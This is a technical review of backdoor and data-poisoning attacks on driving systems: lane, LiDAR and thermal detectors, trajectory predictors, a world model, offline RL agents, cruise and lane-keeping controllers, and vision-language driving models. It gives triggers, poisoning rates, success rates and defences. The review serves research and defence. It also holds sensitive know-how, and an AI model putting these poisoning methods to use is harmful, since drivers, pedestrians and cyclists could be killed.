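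For deleted lanes, the success rate is the share of lanes that disappear. For shifted and rotated lanes, it appears to be the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the false line. In practice, this second measure can't get close to 100 percent, because the detectors often miss even real lanes by more than 20 pixels. On CULane, a poisoned LaneATT model scored 74.2 percent for both accuracy on clean images and attack success with shifted lanes. It had therefore learned the false lanes about as well as the true ones, though 74 percent might look like a partial failure to readers used to image classifiers.

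Choosing the mud's position helped, but less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. It raised the success rate by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points over random placement in the poisoned images, in six tests on two detectors. Size had a larger effect, with success on shifted lanes falling from 74 percent for a trigger 40 pixels wide to 32 percent at 10 pixels. A trigger scattered over the road probably teaches the model to respond to it in many places, whereas the corner patch tested on an object detector had a single position in training.

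The attack succeeded in 57 percent of 100 images taken with real cones on closed roads by day and night. Its success rate against LaneATT had been 74 percent with edited cones in normal conditions. Some drop was likely, because the model had trained only on edited cones and the real ones came in two shapes and colours.

Poisoning 1 percent of the CULane images still gave a success rate of 64 percent with LaneATT. The number of poisoned images is unclear, because the paper gives 1 percent as 177 images but the size of the CULane training set as 88,880, 1 percent of which is about 889.

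### What a LiDAR records

A LiDAR turns the echoes of its infrared pulses into a cloud of 3D points, which can also record the strength of each echo. Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that a pulse that doesn't return counts as empty space, whether a surface absorbed it or there was nothing to hit. The points are sparse and unevenly spread. A trigger therefore has to be a shape that produces its own points or a material that changes the echoes.

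#### An object on the roof

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, SenSys 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on LiDAR object detectors, using a bulky object on the roof of a car as the trigger. The attacker supplies annotated driving data, as the owner of a self-driving car might, and knows the detector's design but has no access to its training. The attacker adds the object's points to some of the cars in a recording and deletes those cars' 3D boxes.

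The researchers looked for the spot on the roof where the object most changed a similar detector's internal features. They poisoned 14 percent of the training frames in KITTI, a standard driving dataset. The PIXOR detector then missed 92 percent of test cars with an 80-centimetre ball at the chosen spot, and 74 percent with the ball at a random spot on the roof. With a 40-centimetre ball in its best position, it missed 71 percent. When only 2 percent of the frames were poisoned, it still missed more than half the cars.

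A car without a bounding box is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving every real box in place. They added fake cars that carried the trigger and had no boxes. These were clusters of points that produce car-like features inside the detector but don't look like cars to people. In a test with 50 people, participants correctly identified the fakes in only 13.5 percent of observations. The attack's success rate was 75 percent.

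They then mounted a LiDAR on a real car and drove it towards a sedan, from 30 metres to 5 metres away. When the sedan had a cargo bag on its roof, the PIXOR detector missed it in 96 percent of 187 frames. With an exercise ball instead, the detector missed it in 97 percent of 130 frames. The attack worked better in these real tests than on the edited KITTI scenes, probably because the tests used one car at close range, whereas a KITTI scene can include distant cars made up of only a few points.

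The backdoor was not very specific. When the researchers replaced the cargo bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase, the detector still missed the car 76 percent of the time. An attacker therefore does not need exactly the same object, but ordinary luggage could also set off the backdoor by accident.

#### Paint that returns more light

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) replaced the bulky object with a flat "Baby on Board" sign on the rear window, about the size of a sheet of paper. The sign is coated with titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters infrared light in many directions, so some of the light reaches the sensor from most angles. The sign stands out because window glass returns few echoes. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's wavelength but not the detector's design.

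The researchers simulated the training examples. They calculated the echo strength from a standard model of how rough surfaces reflect light, averaged over all angles, and gave the sign fewer points on cars further away. They poisoned 15 percent of the KITTI training frames and either shrank or deleted the annotated boxes.

They tested the models on about 500 samples they had recorded with a real LiDAR and camera. The shrinking attack had a success rate of 94 percent with the VoxelNet and SECOND detectors and 90 percent with PointPillars. With 5 percent of the frames poisoned, the rate for VoxelNet was 70 percent. These rates are hard to convert into a number of affected cars because the paper first describes success as the share of samples that set off the backdoor and then, for this attack, as the proportion by which the boxes shrink.

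The sign's material had a large effect. In a test on a detector that also uses a camera, the titanium dioxide sign scored 96 percent, copper 78 percent and aluminium 37 percent. Three paper signs that looked different scored between 46 and 51 percent, so the print made little difference. Because even paper had some effect, a dataset owner shouldn't assume that only special coatings matter. Aluminium did worse than paper, although the theoretical score that the researchers used to choose a material ranked it second.

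Varying the simulated trigger mattered more than simulating it exactly. The attack succeeded 92 percent of the time when the edited points had random echo strengths, compared with 96 percent for calculated strengths and 80 percent for a single fixed value. The drawn laser spots on traffic signs also worked much better when they varied.

For comparison, Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted the attack by Zhang and colleagues to use the same small sign, and its success rate was only 34 to 43 percent. The earlier road tests used a large object on the roof as the trigger, so this result doesn't contradict them.

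#### Leaving the labels correct

Both of these attacks normally rely on false or missing boxes. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, left every label correct. Their trigger is a dense ball of points about two metres across, arranged so that a substitute detector reports a car wherever the ball appears. They added it to cars in 16 of 3,260 KITTI training frames (0.5 percent) and fine-tuned a PointPillars detector on the result. They intended the detector to learn to treat the ball as a sign of a car, and then to report a car when a pedestrian or cyclist carries it.

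An attack counted as successful when the detector no longer found the person and reported a car within three metres of the ball. With the optimised ball, this happened 63 percent of the time for pedestrians and 83 percent for cyclists, an average of 73 percent. A ball with randomly placed points averaged 42 percent. The attack on SECOND used a larger ball, poisoned 10 percent of the frames and accepted a car within five metres, but it averaged 47.5 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for random points. The optimised ball did better only when low-confidence detections were ignored, by 25.5 percent to 8 percent.

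It's uncertain how much of this effect comes from the backdoor. PointPillars missed the person in 99 percent of cases with the optimised ball and 100 percent with the random one. Both tests used poisoned models, so they don't show how often a large cluster of points would hide a pedestrian from a clean model. The optimised ball might also produce some false cars without any poisoning, since the researchers designed it to do so on a clean substitute model. Testing the same ball on an unpoisoned PointPillars model would show how much of the effect depends on poisoning.

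Parsons and Li argue that an attacker would only need to leave an object where data-collection vehicles drive past. If so, the attacker could plant a backdoor without an annotator's help. But this roadside attack remains untested. Parsons and Li added all the trigger points by computer and used 1,000 each time, whereas a real object returns fewer points as it gets further away.

| Attack | Frames poisoned | Annotations | Success on edited data | Success with a real sensor |
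|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object (Zhang and colleagues) | 14% | Boxes deleted | PIXOR 92%, PointPillars 83%, VoxelNet 63% | PIXOR 96 to 97% |
| Coated sign (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 15% | Boxes shrunk | Main results use real recordings | VoxelNet 94%, SECOND 94%, PointPillars 90% |
| Ball of points (Parsons and Li) | 0.5%, or 10% for SECOND | Unchanged | PointPillars 73%, SECOND 47.5% | Not tested |

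### When a camera and a LiDAR work together

Many driving systems combine camera and LiDAR data, which is called fusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest fusion as a defence, because a camera may still find a car that the LiDAR detector misses. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this idea on MVX-Net, a single model that takes both an image and a point cloud. They poisoned only the point clouds in the training data.

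The camera helped against the box-deletion attack, which made 95 percent of cars disappear with the LiDAR-only VoxelNet but 58 percent with MVX-Net, which combines LiDAR and camera data. It gave no protection against the shrinking attack, which succeeded 96 percent of the time, possibly because a photograph gives strong evidence that a car is present while the model depends more on the laser points for the car's exact dimensions. The fusion model needed more poisoning, with success rates of 65 percent at a poisoning rate of 5 percent and 69 percent at 10 percent.

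*BadFusion*, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, puts its trigger in the camera image and leaves the point cloud unchanged. A version adapted to use both sensors scored 63 percent on the shrinking attack in the MVX-Net comparison.

MVX-Net trains on camera and LiDAR data with one shared set of box annotations, so a single false annotation corrupts what it learns from both sensors. A system that trains a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on separate data and compares their results would be harder to attack in this way, because the attacker would have to poison both datasets or rely on one detector overruling the other. Zhang and colleagues propose combining a roof object with a coloured sticker to attack such systems, but they did not test it. Until someone does, the MVX-Net figures shouldn't be generalized to all fusion systems.

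### Temperature as the trigger

A thermal camera records heat as shades of grey. Coloured patterns lose most of their detail in such an image, so Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used a sign with a controllable heater as the trigger. They measured the relation between temperature T and pixel brightness p for their camera:

$$p\approx 1.42\times10^{-4}\,T^4-15.5$$

In a thermal image, a sign at 26.6 °C has a brightness of about 56 on a scale from 0 to 255, and one at 36.8 °C has a brightness of about 245. The researchers could therefore use plain grey blocks as edited triggers.

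As with an ordinary object detector, the attacker relabels cars that carry the trigger as people, or deletes their boxes. On a public set of 13,460 thermal images, a YOLO v5 detector reported cars with the trigger as people 98 percent of the time when the attacker had poisoned 20 percent of the data. This rate fell to 85 percent when 2 percent of the data was poisoned, and to 53 percent when 1 percent was. In a comparison of three detectors, the attack succeeded least often against Faster R-CNN, at 90 percent. These rates count any overlapping "person" box as a success, even if the detector also reports the car, so they may include cars labeled as both, as may some results with ordinary cameras.

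One trigger can also affect several cars if the attacker changes the labels of all cars within a chosen distance of the sign. Enlarging that distance from 50 to 300 pixels raised the success rate from 77 to 98 percent. But it also lowered the detector's score on clean images by 16 points for cars and 32 points for people, a drop that an ordinary test would reveal.

The researchers wanted to switch the backdoor on and off by changing the sign's temperature. When they used only poisoned examples within one temperature range, signs outside that range still triggered the backdoor more than half the time, so they added correctly labeled images of signs at other temperatures. For a cold trigger, the success rate was then 97 percent inside the intended range and 5 percent outside it.

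With real signs and a thermal camera on a moving vehicle in a car park, the switch worked in both directions:

| Temperature used for the trigger in training | Cars reported as people, sign at 26.6 °C or below | Cars reported as people, sign at 36.8 °C or above |
|---|---|---|
| 26.6 °C or below | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| 36.8 °C or above | 6.5% | 97.3% |

Yin and colleagues recorded these videos on one route at an air temperature of 32 degrees, and the poisoned training images also came from real, unedited recordings. The results therefore don't establish that a model trained in one place and season would respond to the trigger in another. A sign at 26.6 degrees is cooler than the air on a hot day but much warmer than winter air, so its contrast with the surroundings would reverse.

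### What survives the change of task or sensor

The basic method from image classification still works here: the attacker pairs a rare feature with a chosen annotation. The feature's rarity matters as much as it did for rotated stop signs. When Zhang and colleagues matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of correctly annotated cars carrying assorted objects on their roofs, the cargo bag's success rate fell from 94 to 77 percent. The correctly labelled signs in the thermal experiment had a similar effect, but in that case the attacker added them on purpose.

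The trigger depends on the sensor. An attacker moving from a camera to a LiDAR has to replace a colour-based trigger with one based on shape or reflectivity, and a thermal camera requires one based on heat. Lane detection still uses photographs, so it needs no such change, and cones or mud can serve as the trigger.

The changes an attacker must make to the annotations depend on what the model outputs. Thermal detectors allow the same edits as ordinary detectors. LiDAR detectors require changes to 3D boxes, which can be given the wrong size as well as the wrong class. For lane detectors, the altered annotation needs a false line that still looks like a lane. Han and colleagues considered defences that search for a trigger class by class, but lane detection has no classes to search.

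Each type of output also needs its own measure of harm. A predicted class is either right or wrong, but a lane can be off by 2 degrees or 25, and a car's box can shrink by a little or a lot. Apart from the test with the small vehicle that hit the trees, these experiments measured only the detector's output.

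## Motion prediction, planning and control

Motion prediction, planning and control deal with a stretch of time, unlike a car's perception models, which describe the scene at one moment. A trigger can therefore be a movement, such as a nearby car braking. *BadHMP* (2024), which attacks models that predict how a person's body will move, notes that existing poisoning methods don't apply directly to sequences of 3D joint positions, and that the altered sequences must stay smooth and natural to escape notice.

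An attack's success is also harder to judge, because a wrong path does harm only if the vehicle follows it. In an open-loop test, researchers only compare the model's output with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car and the model must respond to the car's new position, so only this kind of test can show whether the car recovers a moment later.

### Another car's movement as the trigger

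Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, attacked Autobot, a model that uses the recent movements of the vehicles in a scene to predict the path of one of them, the target vehicle. Their attacker can change only the training data, which consists of scenes from nuScenes. In each poisoned scene, the attacker creates a trigger by adding a vehicle or altering the past path of an existing one, and replaces the target vehicle's recorded future with a braking manoeuvre or a right turn. Someone must later reproduce the trigger by driving on a real road, so it has to be possible and safe for the attacker, while the false future only has to look plausible to someone inspecting the data.

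Researchers score a predicted path by its average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted position $\hat{p}_t$ and the reference position $p_t$ over T moments:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat{p}_t-p_t\rVert$$

Prediction error can be measured against the vehicle's actual path, where a low error means good prediction, or against the attacker's false path, where a low error means the backdoor works. Without poisoning, Autobot's average error on clean data was 3.5 metres.

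Simple triggers worked poorly. When the trigger was a car 25 metres ahead of the target vehicle, poisoning 10 percent of the scenes left an error of 5.6 metres against the attacker's path. Many clean scenes also have a car there, but in those the target vehicle drives on normally, so the model is trained on conflicting examples. A car braking at a random position nearby was even harder to learn. Poisoning 30 percent of the scenes left an error of 4.1 metres against the attacker's path and raised the error on clean data above 5 metres, which a developer would notice.

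Combining the two worked much better. With a car braking in a set position behind the target vehicle, poisoning 5 percent of the scenes was enough. When the trigger was present, predictions were on average 6.7 metres from the target vehicle's actual path if the attacker's chosen prediction was braking, and 4.6 metres if it was a right turn. As with the rotated stop signs, the combination seems to work because few clean scenes contain it. The trigger car was also behind the target vehicle, where it should have had little influence on what that vehicle did next.

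Even when a model was trained only on poisoned scenes, its predictions stayed more than 2 metres from the attacker's path. An image classifier can reproduce a false class exactly, but a braking path depends on the vehicle's speed and the road, so the model has to work out a new one for each scene. A later version of the work, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, reports that 5 percent poisoning is also enough with a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and a second model, Wayformer.

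Messaoud and colleagues tried several defences. One was to check for paths that leave the road. This exposed the false right turns, which raised the share of such paths from 5 to 9 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, but it could not expose the false braking. They also grouped the recorded future paths by shape and estimated that an inspector who looked at fewer than 200 examples would have a 99 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one, even at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. But about 90 examples picked at random would give the same chance, since $0.95^{90}\approx0.01$, and the inspector would still have to recognise a false path, which is harder than finding one.

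#### Redrawing the road to fit the path

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, tried to make false paths harder to recognise. Their attacker slightly changes the past movement of the vehicle nearest the self-driving car and gives that vehicle a malicious future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. The attacker then bends the lanes in the scene's map to fit the false path. An inspector sees a vehicle keeping to its lane, but could find the false bend by comparing the map with the real street.

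They counted an attack as successful when the poisoned model's error on a triggered scene exceeded a clean model's by more than 1 metre, roughly the distance a car in the middle of a lane can drift before leaving it. The clean baseline is sensible because an odd manoeuvre may be hard to predict even without a backdoor. But the measure counts errors in any direction, so it doesn't show that the model predicted the path the attacker wanted.

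With 5 percent of the training scenes poisoned, success rates based on average error were 74 to 77 percent for two models on nuScenes and 78 to 91 percent for four models on Argoverse. The attacker did not need to know the victim's model, since each attack used a different model to design the poison. With access to half the training data, the success rate against HiVT, the most accurate of the Argoverse models, was 86 percent, compared with 91 percent with full access.

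The attack's stealth varied more. HiVT's average error on clean scenes rose from 0.66 metres to between 0.75 and 0.88. The error of another model, MMTransformer, roughly doubled, from 0.70 to at least 1.39 metres, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would be very unlikely to miss.

None of these experiments connected the predictor to a planner. A planner often receives several possible paths for each vehicle, and whether it would brake for a false one depends on how much weight it gives that path.

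### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

*BadDreamer* (June 2026) does follow the error into planning. Its target is VaViM, a world model that receives four frames from a car's front camera and generates the next four. A second model, VaVAM, then plans the car's path. With F for the world model and G for the planner, the pipeline is:

$$(H,\hat{X}_{\text{future}})=F(X_{\text{past}}),\qquad \hat{A}=G(H,c)$$

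X_past is the four observed frames, and X̂_future is the four generated ones. H is the world model's internal representation of how the scene will develop, c is a route command such as "turn left", and Â is the planned path. The planner works from H, so if H omits a rider, the planned path won't take that rider into account.

The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the four past frames of a training window, but leaves the next four frames, which show an empty road, and the recorded driving paths unchanged. Each half of the window looks normal by itself. Only the transition is false, because the approaching rider disappears from one frame to the next. The world model learns to predict that this rider is about to vanish. The researchers then froze the poisoned world model and trained the planner on clean driving paths.

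They edited the rider into the clips, partly by hand and partly with an AI image editor, and matched size, position and lighting to each scene, including rain and night. In the 5 percent setting, 1,500 edited frames yielded 2,613 poisoned training windows, so some frames must have been used in more than one window.

In the table, a forecast fails if none of the four generated frames shows the rider, and a plan fails if the car keeps going when it should slow down or stop. In every row except the fourth, the rider or bicycle appears in all four past frames.

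| Model and input | Forecast fails | Plan fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of windows poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider in some or all past frames | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

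The much lower rates for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle suggest that the model learned a fairly specific trigger. They also make it unlikely that the model just learned to erase anything pasted into a picture, since the researchers made the blue riders the same way. The forecast still dropped the blue rider about a third of the time, so riders who resemble the trigger could set off the backdoor by accident. However, without rates for these look-alikes in an unpoisoned model, it is hard to tell how many of the failures the poisoning caused.

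#### Does the planner fail because the rider vanished?

*BadDreamer* attributes the bad plans to the missing rider, but the results for the 5 percent model only partly support this. The plan failed in 93 percent of the cases where the rider vanished (86.2 out of 92.5), and also in about half of the few cases where the rider stayed visible.

With the 2.5 percent model, the rider stayed visible in the generated frames in 13.8 percent of cases. The plan failed in 83.8 percent of cases, and the plan and forecast both failed in 70.0 percent, so the plan failed alone in 13.8 percent. The planner therefore drove on in every case where the frames still showed the rider, but in only 81 percent of the cases where they didn't. Poisoning clearly corrupted something the planner relies on, since the unpoisoned pipeline rarely failed. It may have corrupted H in ways that don't appear in the generated frames.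 Evaluators therefore can't safely rule out this backdoor by looking at a world model's output frames.

The researchers' method of counting failed plans adds to the doubt. They counted a plan as unsafe if its path continued forward past a small threshold. In their illustration, the clean pipeline responds to the rider by steering left while still moving forward. A rule based only on forward progress can't distinguish that safe response from driving straight at the rider.

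The size of the test is also unclear, because an appendix lists 28 triggered validation windows for the 5 percent setting, but none of the three main rates corresponds to a whole number of windows out of 28. The ordinary quality scores don't reveal the attack, since the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both picture quality and path error.

The paper calls the rider a physical trigger, but every test was open-loop and used an edited image, with no real rider or vehicle. It is unknown whether a person in a yellow jacket would be missing from a moving car's forecast.

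### Passing cars as the trigger

The driving agents in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combine planning and control in one model that outputs steering and throttle directly. They are trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed log and involves no driving during training. Each log entry holds a state (what the car sensed), an action (what it did) and a reward (how good the outcome was). Training aims to find the actions that earn the most reward over a whole journey.

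The trigger is a coordinated manoeuvre by two other cars, for example passing on both sides at the same moment. Writing out such paths by hand, position by position, would be slow. The researchers instead describe the manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. If p(t) is a car's position at time t and R is a region of the road, the three basic rules are:

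$$\begin{aligned}\text{Reach}&:\; p(t)\in R \text{ for some } t\in[t_1,t_2]\\ \text{Avoid}&:\; p(t)\notin R \text{ for all } t\in[t_1,t_2]\\ \text{Stay}&:\; p(t)\in R \text{ for all } t\in[t_1,t_2]\end{aligned}$$

The condition "both cars pass at once" becomes a Reach rule for each car, with regions ahead of the victim and matching time windows. A program gives each attacking car a simple driving style, a starting position and a speed, and runs the scene in a simulator. It then scores how well the resulting paths satisfy the rules, with a positive score meaning that they do. If the score is not positive, the program changes the positions and speeds at random and runs the scene again. The paths look natural because a simulated driver produced them.

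The attacker poisons the log by adding drives in which the manoeuvre takes place. In these drives, the attacker changes the recorded action to a sudden left turn or sudden braking and sets the reward to half the maximum final reward, so that the agent learns to treat the dangerous action as a good one. Poisoned drives made up 10 percent of the data.

At first the backdoor was far too easy to set off. An agent trained to turn left when two cars passed also turned left when only one did. The researchers therefore added an equal number of "patch trajectories", which nearly match the trigger but keep the agent's correct action. This cut the rate at which near-matches made the agent fail its journey from 78–100 percent to at most 13 percent. In the thermal-camera attack, correctly labelled signs at other temperatures served the same purpose.

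The tests were closed-loop and ran in the MetaDrive simulator. The table shows how often the agent failed to reach its destination over 100 journeys when the attacker's goal was a sudden left turn.

| Map | Clean agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Two cars pass at once | One passes, one overtakes | One brakes, one overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
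| Medium | 23% | 15 to 34% | 100% | 89% | 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 21 to 33% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The simplest manoeuvre worked best. Chen and colleagues don't report how often a clean agent fails when facing the same manoeuvres, so the last three columns lack a baseline. The near-miss results partly make up for this, because close traffic alone rarely made the agents fail.

These results come from one learning algorithm. The researchers conclude that the attack also succeeds with two others, but on the hard map it did not succeed with one of them. That algorithm's agent, which only imitated the logged actions, failed 31 percent of journeys with the trigger and 35 percent without it.

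Smoothing the logged actions before training cut the failure rate for sudden braking from 100 percent to between 21 and 31 percent, but had no effect on the rate for the left turn. Clipping gradients and adding noise during training, to limit the influence of unusual examples, changed neither rate.

In a sample of real American traffic recordings, the researchers found that synchronised passing made up 0.13 percent of passing events, or about one in 770. They take this as evidence that the trigger is rare enough to stay hidden. That holds for a single test drive, but a fleet on busy roads would encounter the trigger quite often, and with failure rates near 100 percent, the developer would soon notice unexplained left turns. The backdoor also responded at speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour, although the researchers had tried to limit it to 60.

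### A controller that overreacts to one rhythm

The controllers in Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, are not neural networks at all. They are short formulas that engineers have used for decades, with a few numbers that the designer has to set. Adaptive cruise control is an example. At each step k, the controller measures the distance to the car in front, y_k, and compares it with the desired distance, r_k. The difference is the error e_k. A PID controller, the most common type, sets the acceleration u_k from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing:

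$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\,T_s+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s},\qquad e_k=y_k-r_k$$

T_s is the time between steps. The designer chooses only K_p, K_i and K_d. The other type of controller in the study, LQR, multiplies several measurements, such as distance and relative speed, by a set of numbers K. Designers often compute these numbers from recorded drives, which an attacker can poison.

Suppose the car in front speeds up and slows down in a steady rhythm ω. The car behind responds in the same rhythm, but its swings may be smaller or larger. The ratio between the size of its swings and the size of the disturbance is the gain g(ω). A well-tuned controller keeps the gain low at every rhythm. The attacker wants it to be high at one of them, much as a child's swing goes higher when the pushes come at the right interval. If D is the recorded data and Δ the attacker's changes, the attacker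 solves:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\Big[\max_{\omega}\;g_{D+\Delta}(\omega)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\Delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon$$

The subscript shows that the gain belongs to the controller tuned on the altered data. The constraint keeps the change to every recorded value below a small limit ε. The attacker may alter only a chosen share of the values and must keep the controller stable, because a designer would immediately discard an unstable one. A controller is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away after the disturbance ends.

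This attack alters the training data only to shift the controller's parameters, and the new parameters make the controller vulnerable to the trigger. Unlike in the other attacks, the training data doesn't have to contain the trigger itself, a car speeding up and slowing down in the chosen rhythm. For an LQR lane-keeping controller, altering just 10 percent of the values by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the data raised the peak gain from 1 to 2.5. To choose the changes, however, the attacker needs a model of how the vehicle moves and must know the designer's tuning method.

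#### Crashes in simulation and with small robots

In the cruise-control test, the attacker drives in front, followed by a car with a clean controller and then the victim. When the attacker speeds up and slows down, the middle car copies the movement. The victim overreacts and hits the middle car, leaving the attacker undamaged.

Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations at 72 to 104 km/h. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the manoeuvre caused a crash in 33 percent of tests with a PID controller and 78 percent with LQR. With accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², it always caused a crash. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. In one example, the car in front sped up and slowed down in a cycle of about 11 seconds. The victim was still braking when the car in front accelerated, then sped up to 100 km/h as that car slowed down, and hit it while travelling 19 km/h faster.

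The attacker doesn't have to perform the manoeuvre exactly. Moderate random noise in the attacker's driving didn't change the number of crashes, and 60 percent of them still happened with the strongest noise tested. Stop-and-go traffic with a similar rhythm might therefore set off the backdoor without any attacker, although the study doesn't test this.

For lane keeping, the trigger is a row of patches on the road that makes the measured lane position swing from side to side. The poisoned PID controller let 62 percent of the car's width, about 1.3 metres, cross the lane boundary, and the poisoned LQR controller let 43 percent cross. The clean controllers let 0 percent cross because the researchers set the disturbance to the strength at which a clean car just touches the line, then used the same strength on the poisoned car. The comparison therefore shows how much the poisoning worsened the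 swing, but it doesn't show that a clean car would be safe from stronger patches.

Ordinary safety testing may miss this attack. Acero, a search tool that controls the attacker's car and looks for manoeuvres that cause crashes, found one crash in 30 runs with the poisoned PID controller and none in 30 with LQR. Acero always picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at the next step, but this attack requires the danger to fall for several seconds before it rises.

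The researchers also tested the attack on small robot cars in a laboratory, at 1 m/s. The poisoned follower crashed in half the tests when the leading robot varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, and in all of them when the variation was 0.5 m/s or more. A clean follower never crashed. These speeds are a small fraction of road speeds, but this was a physical closed-loop test, and none of the attacks on prediction and planning described above has been tested that way.

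#### The two defences

One defence is regularisation, which penalises large values in the tuning problem so that small changes in the data have less effect. The table shows the poisoned controllers' peak gain with the most favourable penalty the researchers tried, converted from decibels to a multiple of the disturbance.

| Task and controller | Poisoned | Poisoned, with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
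| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation helped in three cases and had no effect in the worst one. For PID, the penalty applies to K_p, K_i and K_d, so a strong enough penalty shrinks the controller's response to everything, which limits how strong a designer can make it. For LQR, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities in the calculation, and even an unlimited penalty only leads to the controller that a standard least-squares fit to the same poisoned data would give.

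The other defence, for LQR, assumes that somebody may have altered the data and plans for the worst case:

$$\min_{K}\;\text{cost}(K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\omega}g(\omega)\le\gamma\;\text{ for every } \Delta \text{ with } |\Delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon$$

The designer looks for the controller that performs best on the recorded data while keeping its peak gain below a limit γ for every change up to size ε that an attacker may have made. This sets infinitely many conditions, one for each possible change Δ. The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, turns them into a single condition that a computer can check. The resulting controller responded much like a clean one, and the attacker could not cause a crash in simulation. The guarantee holds only if the real changes are no larger than the ε the designer assumed. Few defences for neural networks offer a comparable guarantee, which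 is possible here because the controller is so simple.

### Whether the next stage corrects the error

| Attack | What must be altered | Who holds such data | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing rider (*BadDreamer*) | The past frames in 5% of video windows | Suppliers of front-camera video | Planned path, open-loop |
| Passing cars (Chen and colleagues) | Added drives with false actions and rewards, 10% of the log, plus near-misses | Suppliers of complete driving logs | Simulated car, closed-loop |
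| Rhythm in the traffic (Burbano and colleagues) | Small changes to recorded measurements and commands | Fleet operators, or anyone who controls their data loggers | Small robot cars, closed-loop |

The vanishing rider attack needs the least access, since someone who can supply only video could carry it out without seeing the driving records. A log supplier fits Chen and colleagues' attack better than the attacker they assume, who works at an annotation company. They mention the contractor that labelled nuScenes, but its annotators drew boxes around objects and had no reason to touch the car's steering record, still less a reward, which a developer could also recompute after receiving the log. BADControl requires changes that are less obvious than in either of these attacks, but its attacker must reach numerical records that seldom leave a company, through a compromised logger or an outside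 data supplier.

Whether a later stage can correct an error depends on whether it has other evidence. In the BadDreamer pipeline, the planner relies on the world model's representation of the scene. A separate detector running on the current camera image might still detect the rider and make the car brake, but nobody has tested this combination against the attack. The reinforcement-learning agent outputs the steering command directly, so there is no later stage to correct its errors.

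A car's controller normally corrects small errors from earlier stages. In the lane-keeping experiment, the patches corrupted the measured lane position in the same way for both cars, but the clean controller still kept its car in the lane, while the poisoned one steered its car across the line. In the cruise-control experiment, the middle car had a clean controller that worked as intended, yet by following the attacker it passed the trigger on to the car behind.

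## Driving and robot models that take instructions in language

Some newer driving and robot models take a sentence as part of their input. A vision-language model answers in words, for example by recommending what a car should do next. A vision-language-action model outputs the movement itself. At each moment t, it computes

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(I_t,\,T,\,s_t)$$

where I_t is the camera images, T is the instruction, s_t is the state of the machine (such as the joint angles of a robot arm) and a_t is the next action. Any of the three inputs can carry a trigger, so an attacker can use an object in view, a phrase in the instruction or even the pose in which an arm starts.

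Developers usually take a large general model and fine-tune it on a small set of question-answer pairs or demonstrations, which are recordings of somebody performing the task. The robot experiments below used 50 to 200 clean demonstrations for each task, so one percent of such a dataset can be just two recordings.

### Everyday objects as triggers

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, presented the first backdoor attack that uses real objects as triggers against vision-language driving models. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, makes a model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a chosen object is in view. They assume the attacker supplies the finished model and therefore controls its training.

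The false label here is text that has to suit the scene. The researchers started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and used an image-editing model to add the trigger object. They asked the unpoisoned model for a safe action in each edited scene, then used a second language model to replace that action with the dangerous one. During training, they paired the poisoned examples with the original images and ordinary answers.

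Both precautions reduced false activations. When the researchers used one fixed sentence as the false answer, the backdoor activated on at least 95 percent of images with a football or balloon, but also on 35 to 83 percent of images without the object. When they left out the paired clean examples, it activated on at least 96 percent of ordinary images.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, the more vulnerable of the two models they tested.

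| Trigger | Edited images: brake | Edited images: accelerate | Real photographs: brake | Real photographs: accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 70% | 65% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 70% | 92% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 92% | 92% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | not tested | not tested |

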